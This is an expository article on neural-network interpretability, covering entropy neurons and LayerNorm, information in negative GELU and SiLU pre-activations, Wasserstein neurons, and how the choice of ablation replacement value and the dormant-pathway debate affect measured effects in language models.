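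The explanation is in the unembedding matrix, which in GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues decomposed the matrix into 768 directions, ordered by how strongly each one affects the logits. The strength falls sharply to nearly zero around the 755th direction, so the last dozen or so barely affect the logits. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. This lengthens the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides the whole stream, including the part that determines the logits, by a larger number.

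If the logits for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an entropy neuron raises the divisor by half, the logits become 1.33, 0.67 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. The model still prefers the first token but is less confident in it. (In practice β adds a fixed amount to each logit, which the division doesn't touch.)

The neuron's direct contribution to the logits is small here, but its activation may not be. A neuron usually has to add a large vector to the stream to change the divisor much. Suppose the stream has a length of 10, all of it in directions that the unembedding reads. A neuron that adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to this raises the length only to √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05, so the logits shrink by 0.5%. To divide the logits by 1.5, it would have to add a vector of length about 11, which is longer than the stream.

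A smaller contribution can have more influence if the stream already has a large component in the ignored directions. Suppose the stream still has length 10, but with a component of 8 in directions that the unembedding reads and a component of 6 in a direction that it ignores. Adding 1 to the 6 raises the length to √(8² + 7²) ≈ 10.6, so normalisation shrinks the logits by about 6%. The neuron's contribution is the same as before, but its influence on the logits is about twelve times as large because of what other parts of the network have already written to the stream.

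### Ablation with the divisor held fixed

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by mean-ablating each neuron in two ways. In both, they recorded how much the model's loss changed, ignoring the sign so that rises on some tokens wouldn't cancel falls on others. In the first version, they let the final LayerNorm compute a new divisor, which gives the total effect. In the second, they kept the original divisor, which leaves only the direct effect. The share that depends on LayerNorm is then

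share = 1 − direct effect / total effect

For example, if ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.020 in the first version and 0.004 in the second, the share is 80%.

In GPT-2 Small, six entropy neurons were compared with 100 random neurons from the same layer on 25,600 tokens of web text. Holding the divisor fixed did not significantly change the effect of the random neurons, but it substantially changed that of the entropy neurons, whose direct effect was in some cases only a small fraction of the total. The share of the entropy neurons' effect that depended on LayerNorm was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, where most of the effect did not depend on LayerNorm.

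Some of this variation may come from training. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a small Pythia model, one trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and one without. The dropout version had a more pronounced set of directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The researchers suspect that dropout encourages entropy neurons to form, though they didn't rule out such neurons in models trained without it.

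Their best-studied neuron is certainly active when its effect is largest. They gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which the model can predict with high confidence. The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially during the repeat. When the researchers capped the activation of one of them, neuron 2378 of the last layer, at its average over the first 100 tokens, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, which means the neuron had been making the model less confident.

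Reducing the model's confidence in this way increases the loss slightly when the model is right, but decreases it much more when the model is confidently wrong. In one example from web text, the neuron activated after "Skin Peeling and Mes" and limited the loss by reducing the model's confidence. The model had given "otherapy" a high probability, but the writer had misspelled the word as "Mesotheraphy".

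### Later tests of entropy neurons

If entropy neurons work through the divisor, they should stop working when the divisor can't change. Baroni and colleagues replaced the divisor, σ, with a fixed number in GPT-2 models, one normalisation layer at a time, and trained each model a little further after every replacement. The models without LayerNorm predicted text almost as well as the originals. For GPT-2 XL, loss on filtered text rose by about 0.03.

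They then mean-ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. This increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. With a fixed divisor, these neurons can affect the output only through their direct contribution to the logits, so the result confirms that this contribution is negligible. It also shows that the extra training didn't give them another function. However, extra training alone had already weakened their effect considerably in a comparison model that kept its LayerNorm.

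The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, as we would expect if it had lost a way of lowering its confidence. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original model. Baroni and colleagues think this drop is too large for the entropy neurons alone to explain, and suggest that the attention and MLP layers may also work less well when their inputs vary in size.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) asked whether entropy neurons also influence which answer a model gives. Their prompts stated something false and then repeated the start of the sentence, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" or answer "France" from memory. The researchers mean-ablated all of a model's entropy neurons together and counted how often the model switched between copying, answering from memory and giving some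 other answer.

It switched on only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts, depending on the model. That was more than for at least 91% of random sets of the same size, so the neurons seem unusual, but the effect is small. The evidence is also mixed for the paper's claim that they hold back copying. In Llama-3-8B, ablating these neurons changed 6.2% of the answers from neither source to the copied answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. But it changed only 0.5% of the answers from memory to the copied answer, compared with 0.9% for random neurons.

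Changing the divisor can't account for most of these switches. Tighidet and colleagues had the models always choose the highest-scoring token, and dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change which token scores highest. Apart from the influence of β, the switches must come from what the neurons still contribute directly to the logits.

They also found that entropy neurons have shorter output weights than other neurons in Llama-3-8B, whereas in GPT-2 they have longer ones. A search for long weights in Llama-3-8B could therefore have missed them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used long weights as a criterion for identifying entropy neurons when comparing base models with versions given further training, such as chat models. The two versions largely shared the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, and the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain why the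 versions differ in confidence. That conclusion seems too strong if it rests on the weights alone, since neurons with the same weights can activate differently if earlier layers have changed.

### The cost of ignoring the divisor

Researchers often estimate a component's direct effect using direct logit attribution, which multiplies the component's output by the unembedding matrix and keeps the normalisation divisor fixed at its value from the original run. This is the earlier calculation, a × (w_out · u), with the rescaling now included as a constant. For an entropy neuron, the estimate is close to zero even when ablating the neuron noticeably changes the loss.

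The error affects attention heads as well as these unusual neurons. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimate with the true direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small. The true effect includes how subtracting the head's output changes the divisor. On average, the estimates were off by 49% of the size of the true effects. In the version without LayerNorm, the error was zero because the divisor is constant. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), a forerunner of this work, had proposed doing interpretability research on such a model instead of the original, partly for this reason.

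Baroni and colleagues also used the first-order rule to estimate the effect of replacing the whole residual stream at one position, on prompts about who gave something to whom. Removing LayerNorm did not make these estimates more accurate, so most of their error must come from the model's other nonlinear steps.

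## Information carried by negative pre-activations

A ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation outputs exactly zero, so it adds nothing to the residual stream for later layers to amplify. SiLU and GELU turn negative pre-activations into small negative numbers, so a neuron that looks inactive can still make a small contribution, which later layers can amplify. Many newer models use SiLU (also called Swish, the function in the gated neurons described earlier), and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* lists Llama 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 among them.

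### The negative side of GELU and SiLU

For a pre-activation z, the two functions are:

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z × 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Some values:

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 1.762 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
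| −6 | 0 | about 0 | −0.015 |

ReLU outputs zero for pre-activations of −0.5 and −3, but GELU gives outputs that differ by 0.15. Although the neuron seems "inactive" in both cases, this difference can change the model's answer if the answer is sensitive enough to the neuron.

As the pre-activation falls below zero, the outputs of GELU and SiLU dip and then rise back towards zero. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, give the lowest values as −0.170 for GELU and −0.278 for SiLU, which the functions reach at pre-activations of about −0.75 and −1.28. SiLU rises slowly, and at a pre-activation of −3 its output is still about half its lowest value.

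Because of the dip, the nonlinearity nearly erases some differences between pre-activations, such as the one between −0.5 and −1 under GELU. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose pre-activation is highest on speech verbs such as "whispered" and lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, mostly on "is" and "are". The average pre-activation is −2.0. GELU turns −2 into −0.046 and anything below −6 into practically 0, so a gap of more than 4 shrinks to less than 0.05.

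### Wasserstein neurons and mapping difficulty

In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025; later version at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026), Kong, Ning and colleagues tested whether language models use the information in negative pre-activations. They focused on Wasserstein neurons, which Sawmya and colleagues (2025) had identified in work on removing weights from networks.

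A Wasserstein neuron is one whose pre-activations, collected over a body of text, have a distribution far from a bell curve. To measure this, the researchers rescale each neuron's pre-activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and compute their Wasserstein distance from a standard bell curve. This is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance would be large for a neuron whose pre-activations bunch around two separate values. The researchers then rank the neurons in each layer by this distance and choose a cutoff, such as the top 1%, for which ones count as Wasserstein neurons.

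Neurons with a high score also tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. A second quantity, mapping difficulty, measures this directly on random pairs of inputs:

mapping difficulty = average of (pre-activation gap / median gap) ÷ (input distance / largest input distance)

If two inputs are 0.2 of the largest distance apart and their pre-activations differ by three times the median gap, the pair contributes 3 / 0.2 = 15 to the average. A pair 0.6 apart whose pre-activations differ by the median gap contributes 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7. Kong and colleagues call neurons with a high mapping difficulty "entangled". These neurons give very different pre-activations to similar inputs, so "entangled" doesn't mean the same as "polysemantic".

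The two measures largely identify the same neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% by Wasserstein distance and the top 1% by mapping difficulty share 80% to 91% of their members in each layer, based on the overlaps that Kong and colleagues report. The neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance overlap only 39% to 69% with those whose distributions are most skewed, so a high Wasserstein distance doesn't just reflect skew.

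### Clamping only the negative side

For a chosen set of neurons, Kong and colleagues replaced every negative pre-activation with 0 and left the positive ones alone:

z′ = max(z, 0)

GELU and SiLU both output 0 at 0, so the chosen neurons now output 0 for negative pre-activations, as they would with ReLU. In gated models, the researchers clamped the gate's weighted sum. A gate of 0 makes the product 0, so the intervention zero-ablates the neuron only on tokens where its gate sum is negative.

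They compared the result with two controls. In one, they clamped the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer. In the other, they clamped neurons, starting with those with the lowest Wasserstein distance, until perplexity had risen as much as in the main experiment. The second control matters because a model that predicts text badly may also do badly on grammar, whichever neurons were clamped.

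Clamping the most entangled 2% of neurons in each layer doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and clamping 5% doubled it in Qwen3 8B. Clamping random sets of the same size did far less damage. Clamping the most entangled 1% did as much damage as clamping roughly the least entangled 20% in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

They then tested grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering many constructions. TSE has about 350,000 pairs covering three: subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as "herself", and words such as "ever" that need a suitable context. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right.

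| Model | Test | Unchanged | Top 1% clamped | Perplexity-matched | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

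When Kong and colleagues clamped Wasserstein neurons in Llama and Mistral, accuracy on TSE fell almost to chance, while the matched control slightly improved it. They correctly report that only the Wasserstein condition produced large drops, but the contrast is much weaker in Qwen. On BLiMP, Qwen lost 1.9 points with its Wasserstein neurons clamped and 1.2 with the matched control.

Qwen also departs from the pattern on eight tests of reasoning, reading and general knowledge. On average, clamping the Wasserstein neurons lowered Llama's score by about 4 points and Mistral's by 1, while the matched control lowered them by 11 and 8. In these two models, then, clamping the Wasserstein neurons hurt grammar more, and the matched control hurt performance on the other tests more. Qwen lost about 2 points either way, so the evidence that these neurons specialise in grammar is good for two of the three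 models.

In Llama, clamping the Wasserstein neurons raised the loss more than the matched control did, most of all on determiners such as "the", auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation. Nouns, ordinary verbs, adjectives and adverbs did not show this extra loss.

### Thousands of neurons, and one of them

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLP layers. One per cent is about 143 neurons per layer, or nearly 4,600 in the whole model, and the 2% that doubled perplexity is about 9,200. Doubling perplexity adds 0.69 to the average loss, so if the neurons' effects added up, each neuron would add less than 0.0001. By the same crude arithmetic, a Wasserstein neuron in Llama does about 35 times as much damage as one of the least entangled neurons, but its individual effect is still tiny.

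The neurons probably don't contribute equally and independently. Clamping a few of them could cause most of the damage, or many could matter only when others are clamped too. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and it gives no reason to expect that clamping one Wasserstein neuron would noticeably change an answer.

Kong and colleagues also examined a single neuron in Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model that uses GELU without gates. They drew 1,000 random pairs of tokens and selected the ten that neuron 5176, in the second MLP layer, separated most relative to the distance between their inputs. Most were pairs of function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much further below zero than the other. GELU maps a very negative value, such as −3, close to 0, but maps a mildly negative one, such as −0.5, to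 a clearly negative output.

Other neurons in the layer make similarly specific distinctions. Neuron 1168 separates "and" from other tokens, and neuron 5776 separates numerals. Collecting the texts that activate these neurons most strongly could miss a distinction between two negative values. The researchers did not clamp neuron 5176 on its own, so the case shows what the neuron distinguishes but not how much the model's output depends on it.

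### Early layers

The damage in Llama came mostly from the early layers. When Kong and colleagues clamped layers in groups of four, clamping the first group alone increased errors on "ever" and similar words by 20%. On BLiMP, performance fell most on ellipsis and subject-verb agreement. Errors grew steadily as they also clamped later groups.

Pairs with two negative pre-activations are also most common in early layers. In Pythia 1.4B, they made up at least 30% of the most separated pairs in every layer except the first. The second layer had the most, and they became common there quickly during training. When the researchers clamped 5% of the neurons at successive stages of Pythia's training, clamping harmed the model's grammar more at the stages where those neurons' pre-activations had moved further from a bell curve.

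*Input differentiation via negative computation*, a 2025 workshop paper by Kong, Ning and Shavit, had already reported that Wasserstein neurons are more common in larger models. However, pairs with two negative pre-activations are not more common in larger models. In Llama, most of the strongly separated pairs have one positive and one negative pre-activation. Clamping did more harm in layers with more doubly negative pairs, but Kong and colleagues treat this as only suggestive. Clamping sets both members of such a pair to 0, which erases the difference between them, whereas a pair with one positive member keeps some of its difference. Clamping therefore removes more distinctions from a layer with many doubly negative pairs, whether or not those distinctions matter for grammar.

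### Lost distinctions or a shifted average

Suppose a GELU neuron outputs −0.154 on half of the tokens and −0.004 on the other half, for an average of −0.079. Clamping both outputs to 0 erases the difference between the two kinds of token and also raises the average by 0.079. Later layers learned their weights with the old average, so the shift could do harm even if no later layer used the difference.

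Setting both outputs to −0.079 would erase the difference and leave the average unchanged. Neither of the two main controls does this. Clamping random neurons also shifts their averages but did little harm, so a shift isn't damaging in itself. But Wasserstein neurons may have larger shifts, or later layers may be more sensitive to those shifts. The second control matches the total damage to perplexity, not the size of the shift.

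Kong and colleagues also tested other changes to the same kind of neuron. Replacing SiLU with ReLU on the positive side only, which slightly changes the positive outputs, made almost no difference. Removing the positive outputs altogether did more damage than removing the negative ones, so most of what these neurons contribute still comes from their positive outputs. Reversing the sign of the negative outputs while keeping their size, in 2% of neurons per layer, raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2277.

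They conclude from this last result that the sign carries essential information, but the result doesn't settle the question about the average. In the example, reversing the sign turns −0.154 and −0.004 into 0.154 and 0.004. The two outputs are still 0.15 apart, but the average has moved by 0.158, twice as far as under clamping. We would expect greater damage if the shift were the problem, but also if later layers used these values and received the opposite of the right ones. Telling the two explanations apart would require a replacement that preserves the average, and none of the variants does so.

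### Small gates and large second factors

In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, a negative gate sum doesn't guarantee a low activation, because the gate multiplies a second weighted sum that can be large. If the gate sum is −4, SiLU outputs −0.072, and with a second sum of 10 the activation is −0.72. Kong and colleagues selected and clamped neurons by the gate sum alone, so their results for these three models don't show how many of the removed activations were close to zero. The Pythia result is more direct evidence about low activations, since a GELU neuron without a gate can't output less than −0.170.

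The two sums can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases:

| Gate's sum | Second sum | Gate after SiLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |

Compared with a positive gate, a mildly negative one reverses and weakens the neuron's effect for the same second sum. An activation of 0.81 could therefore come from two negative sums or two positive ones, and the text that produces it may be quite different in the two cases. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a neuron's example texts by the four sign combinations of the two sums and shows how often each occurs.

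Gerstner and Schütze built it after finding a neuron that seems to use the reversal. Their 2025 paper on gated neurons describes neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B, whose output weights point away from the word "again". When its activation is positive, the neuron lowers the score of "again", often where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". But on the token "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate is weakly negative and the second sum is positive. This makes the activation a small negative number (a gate sum of −0.5 and a second sum of 0.7, for example, would give −0.13). Because the output weights point away from "again", multiplying them by a negative activation raises the word's score.

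Gerstner and Schütze claim that this is the first demonstration that negative values of SiLU can play a crucial role in a transformer. "Crucial" is too strong, because they inferred the neuron's role from its weights and from example texts without ablating it. We therefore don't know whether "again" would have ranked lower without that −0.13. They also chose neurons from the last few layers that they expected to be interpretable, and they say that their interpretations may not apply to other neurons.

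Multiplying the two factors can also hide structure that is visible in each factor separately. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a third. It measured how far each neuron's response concentrated on a single repeating frequency, a sign that the neuron has a clear role in the calculation. In one gated model, the score was 0.36 for the gate and 0.37 for the second factor, but only 0.22 for their product. A simple linear classifier could still read the correct answer from the products of all the neurons together, so the information was still present but harder to see in single neurons.

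### Nearly closed gates acting together

At any token, most gates have a negative sum. Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined ten gated models and found that 62% to 83% of the gates in the middle layers had a sum of zero or less. They call such a gate closed, and say it "leaks" because it still passes on a small negative multiple of the second sum.

Their main finding concerns neurons whose output weights point broadly the same way as the weights that compute the second sum. These make up between 53% and 91% of the neurons in those layers. Such a neuron adds more of the direction it reads when its gate is open, and subtracts a little of it when the gate is closed. One neuron's subtraction has little effect, but thousands of neurons do this at the same token, and together they shrink much of what the layer reads. On average, the layer's output cancels between 15% and 46% of a direction that an earlier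 layer has written into the residual stream, although it amplifies a fifth to a third of individual directions.

Patrawala and colleagues (2025) had noticed that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other and suggested that later layers remove unsuitable features that earlier ones write. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found no sign of such selection. In all ten models, the next layer shrank the previous layer's output at the current token less than it shrank that layer's output from another token. There is probably no particular neuron that removes a given feature, because the shrinking comes from a very large number of nearly closed gates and applies to almost anything the layer reads.

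This suggests that clamping may have damaged the gated models Llama and Mistral partly by removing a constant multiplier. Suppose a gate's value is −0.15 on every token where it is closed. The value carries no information about which of those tokens is being processed, yet clamping it to 0 removes −0.15 times the second sum each time. One could test this explanation by setting each closed gate to its average negative value instead of 0, which would keep the multiplier and remove only the variation from token to token.

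Dam and Gopalakrishnan also removed the negative side gradually while continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B. The cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions, which measures how far they point in opposite directions, went from −0.184 to 0.021, so the cancellation disappeared. With the same training and an unchanged SiLU, it stayed at −0.170. Loss in the model without the negative side rose by 0.165, equivalent to an 18% rise in perplexity. With only two runs, they could not detect a loss in performance in 51-million-parameter models trained from the start without the negative side. Kong and colleagues doubled perplexity in much larger models by clamping 2% to 5% of neurons, but they did not train the models further to let them adjust.

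## How the replacement value decides what counts as a large effect

Setting a neuron's activation to 0 can give very different results from setting it to its average. The choice matters most for a neuron that is usually active but has low activation on the input being studied.

### Silence as a signal

Suppose a neuron raises the logit for "are" relative to "is". Its activation averages 3.0 over a large body of text, but after "The parent" it is only 0.1. Its sensitivity is 0.5. The logit for "are" is 1.0 below that for "is", so the model correctly prefers "is".

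Zero ablation lowers the activation by 0.1. By the first-order rule, this changes the logit difference by −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05, from −1.0 to −1.05, and the answer stays the same. Mean ablation raises the activation by 2.9 and changes the logit difference by 2.9 × 0.5 = +1.45, from −1.0 to 0.45, so the answer changes to "are".

The second result shows that the answer depends on the neuron being less active than usual. It doesn't show that an activation of 0.1 strongly influences the output, since removing that activation made almost no difference. If the neuron is active after plural subjects and quiet after singular ones, its low activation gives later layers information about the subject.

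The opposite can happen with a neuron that is always strongly active, like those Yavuz selected in Qwen3-0.6B. Zero ablation would typically change their activations about twenty times as much as mean ablation, although most of the activation it removed would be the same on every question.

### Five replacement values

Peak ablation replaces an activation with the neuron's most common value, and optimal ablation replaces it with the constant that reduces the model's performance least across a task. Both are alternatives to the zero, mean and resample ablations described earlier.

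To compare all five, suppose the neuron's activation is close to 0 on 40% of prompts and close to 5 on the other 60%, which gives the average of 3.0. Suppose also that its sensitivity is 0.5 on every prompt, and that we measure the damage by the average squared change in the logit difference across all prompts.

| Method | Replacement | Change after "The parent" | Average squared change over all prompts |
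|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.05 | 3.75 |
| Mean | 3 | +1.45 | 1.5 |
| Resample | 0 or 5 | −0.05 or +2.45 | 3.0 |
| Peak | 5 | +2.45 | 2.5 |
| Optimal | 3 | +1.45 | 1.5 |

Zero ablation does the least damage on this prompt but the most across all prompts, because 0 is close to the neuron's activation here and far from its activation on most other prompts.

Zero ablation tests whether the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream matters on this input. Mean ablation tests whether the activation's difference from its average matters, and peak ablation tests whether its difference from its most common value does. Resample ablation tests whether the output would change if the neuron behaved as it does on some other input. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do on a whole task if the neuron's activation carried no information about the input.

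Optimal ablation needs multiple inputs. On a single prompt, the constant that best preserves the model's output is the neuron's original activation, so the measured damage would always be zero.

In the example, the best constant is the average, because the output is linear in the activation and the damage is a squared error. Neither condition generally holds in a real model, so researchers have to search for the best constant. Li and Janson start from the average and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise the loss.

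### Deletion and spoofing

Any of these replacements can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model processes the input as if it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, because none of the replacements depends on the current input. If one raises the loss more than another, the difference must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by construction. Resample ablation can't do better on average, because its loss is the average of the losses from many replacement values, and an average can't be lower than the lowest loss in it.

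They compared the methods on a standard test for GPT-2 Small. A prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" names two people and repeats one, and the model should give the other name. They ablated each attention head and each MLP block separately and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

They also tried counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a copy of the same prompt with different names. Because so much of the prompt stays the same, they consider this the best of the older methods at isolating the effect of deletion. The table shows how much of each method's damage remained under optimal ablation for the median component. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from counterfactual ablation (1 is perfect agreement).

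| Method | Damage remaining under optimal ablation | Agreement with counterfactual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By their reasoning, spoofing caused about 89% of the damage from zero-ablating the median component. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently, so the choice of method affects which components look important as well as how important they look. But these components are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and the proportions could be very different for single neurons.

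Replacing a neuron's activation with a value it often takes can still cause spoofing. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's activation can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Changing only that neuron therefore nearly always creates a combination of activations that the model never produces. This may be harmless if later layers respond to the old and new values in the same way, so an unusual combination doesn't prove that the measured effect is false.

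A model trained with dropout would learn to treat an activation of 0 as carrying no information, so zero ablation would cause much less spoofing. But it would be a different model, and would probably spread each computation over more components.

Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may make the model use mechanisms it did not previously use for a task, especially if several routes could lead to the same answer. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because maintaining many unused routes would waste capacity. Their definition also doesn't restrict the replacement constant to values that the component normally takes.

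### The most common value

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation. They assume that each neuron has a default activation, usually zero, and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. Peak ablation replaces the neuron's activation with this default. To find it, they divide the neuron's recorded activations into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the bin with the most activations. They expect a replacement far from the default to add noise to the residual stream as well as remove information.

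The neurons in this study are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs before the final weight matrix, not MLP neurons, and no nonlinearity favours positive values there. Most have activations centred on zero, but a minority do not. In RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, one neuron's activations have two peaks, both away from zero. An activation of 0 would be unusual for such a neuron and could in principle be a signal, but the researchers did not test whether later layers use it as one.

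They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons, 10% more at a time, in three language models and an image classifier called ViT. They repeated the experiment with three random selections. This table gives the loss with half of the attention neurons ablated, where lower is better:

| Method | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 2.24 | 1.89 | 3.75 | 0.77 |
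| Peak | 2.93 | 2.35 | 5.00 | 2.52 |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 | 5.19 | 2.47 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 | 5.33 | 2.46 |
| Best form of resampling | 4.26 | 4.52 | 7.85 | 3.22 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three language models, but in OPT and Mistral its advantage over mean ablation was about as large as the variation between random selections. In ViT, peak, mean and zero ablation did not differ meaningfully. This is unsurprising, because the three replacement values are nearly the same for a neuron whose activations are symmetric around zero.

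Resampling did much more damage, partly because of the inputs used. Pochinkov and colleagues took replacement activations from random characters, random tokens or text generated by OPT for the language models, and from random pixels for ViT. Resampling from ordinary text might have done less damage. No method was best throughout, though, since resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss in RoBERTa when they ablated 90% of the neurons.

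We can't tell from these results which method to use for a single low-activation neuron. A small error in the replacement value may not matter at all for one neuron, but it can do a lot of damage when repeated across thousands.

### Dormant pathways

A more serious objection is that an intervention can create an effect that is absent from the normal run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction dormant if replacing its value with the one from another real input leaves the output almost unchanged, but some other value would change the output substantially.

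They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output but is always 0. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

Now suppose we run the network on x = 1, which gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and replace part of that state with the corresponding part from a run on x = 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). If we copy only the component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5.

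In normal use, neither of the chosen direction's two units carries the input to the output, although this result looks like evidence that the direction does. Of the two units, only h₁ differs between the runs, and it has no influence on the output. The intervention transfers half of that difference to h₂, which then changes the output. Copying h₂ alone would have done nothing, because it is 0 in both runs.

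Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the same task, completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier research had found that some attention heads signal which of the two names appears twice and that later heads use this signal. An MLP layer between these two sets of heads seemed to contribute little.

They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which direction to copy between two runs to change the output in a chosen way. Copying one learned direction in that MLP layer reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%. Copying the whole layer's activations instead increased it by 8%, making the model slightly more confident in the right name.

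The layer has 3,072 neurons, and its output weights turn their activations into only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 independent directions therefore have no effect on the output, like h₁ in the small example. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay along these, copying the rest reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so such a direction need not reflect anything the MLP learned.

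The method doesn't always produce such results. A direction it found in the residual stream just after this layer removed 140.7% of the logit difference, enough to make the wrong name score higher on average. Removing the part of the direction that the most relevant later heads ignore reduced this only to 127.5%.

### The reply to the dormant pathway argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, show in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the ignored part of a direction is an unreliable test. In the small network, h₃ also fails the test, even though everyone agrees that it carries the input.

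The output is 2 × h₂ + h₃, so raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves it unchanged. The direction h₃ lies partly along this direction, which doesn't affect the output. The rest of h₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying only this part from the run on x = 5 to the run on x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. That is 20% of the original effect, although h₃ is the only unit that passes the input on in normal use.

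They argue more generally that the activations produced by real inputs will usually vary partly in directions that later steps ignore. In their view, the cases that Makelov and colleagues found reflect how the network represents information and are not illusions.

They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because copying the MLP direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference but changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts. If a model gives one name a probability of 0.505, lowering this to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without affecting its behaviour. This comparison is misleading because the average logit difference on the task was about 3.5. Removing 46.7% of that would lower the odds for the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one direction in one layer.

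Wu and colleagues' criticism applies more strongly to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction learned this way may not work for any other facts, and that it shows only that the model can be made to return the other prompt's answer.

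The two groups disagree less about the MLP layer than their papers suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and concluded that the layer carries hardly any information about the position of the names. Their counterexample doesn't explain why copying the whole layer failed to reproduce the effect, because in the small network, copying all three hidden units changes the output from 1 to 5, just as copying h₃ alone does.

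The MLP layer may contain a real signal that something else in the layer cancels. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that strong signals would often cancel almost exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to first order, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying all of it. If we apply this to the MLP layer, the rest of the layer must have an effect of about −8 − 46.7 ≈ −55%.

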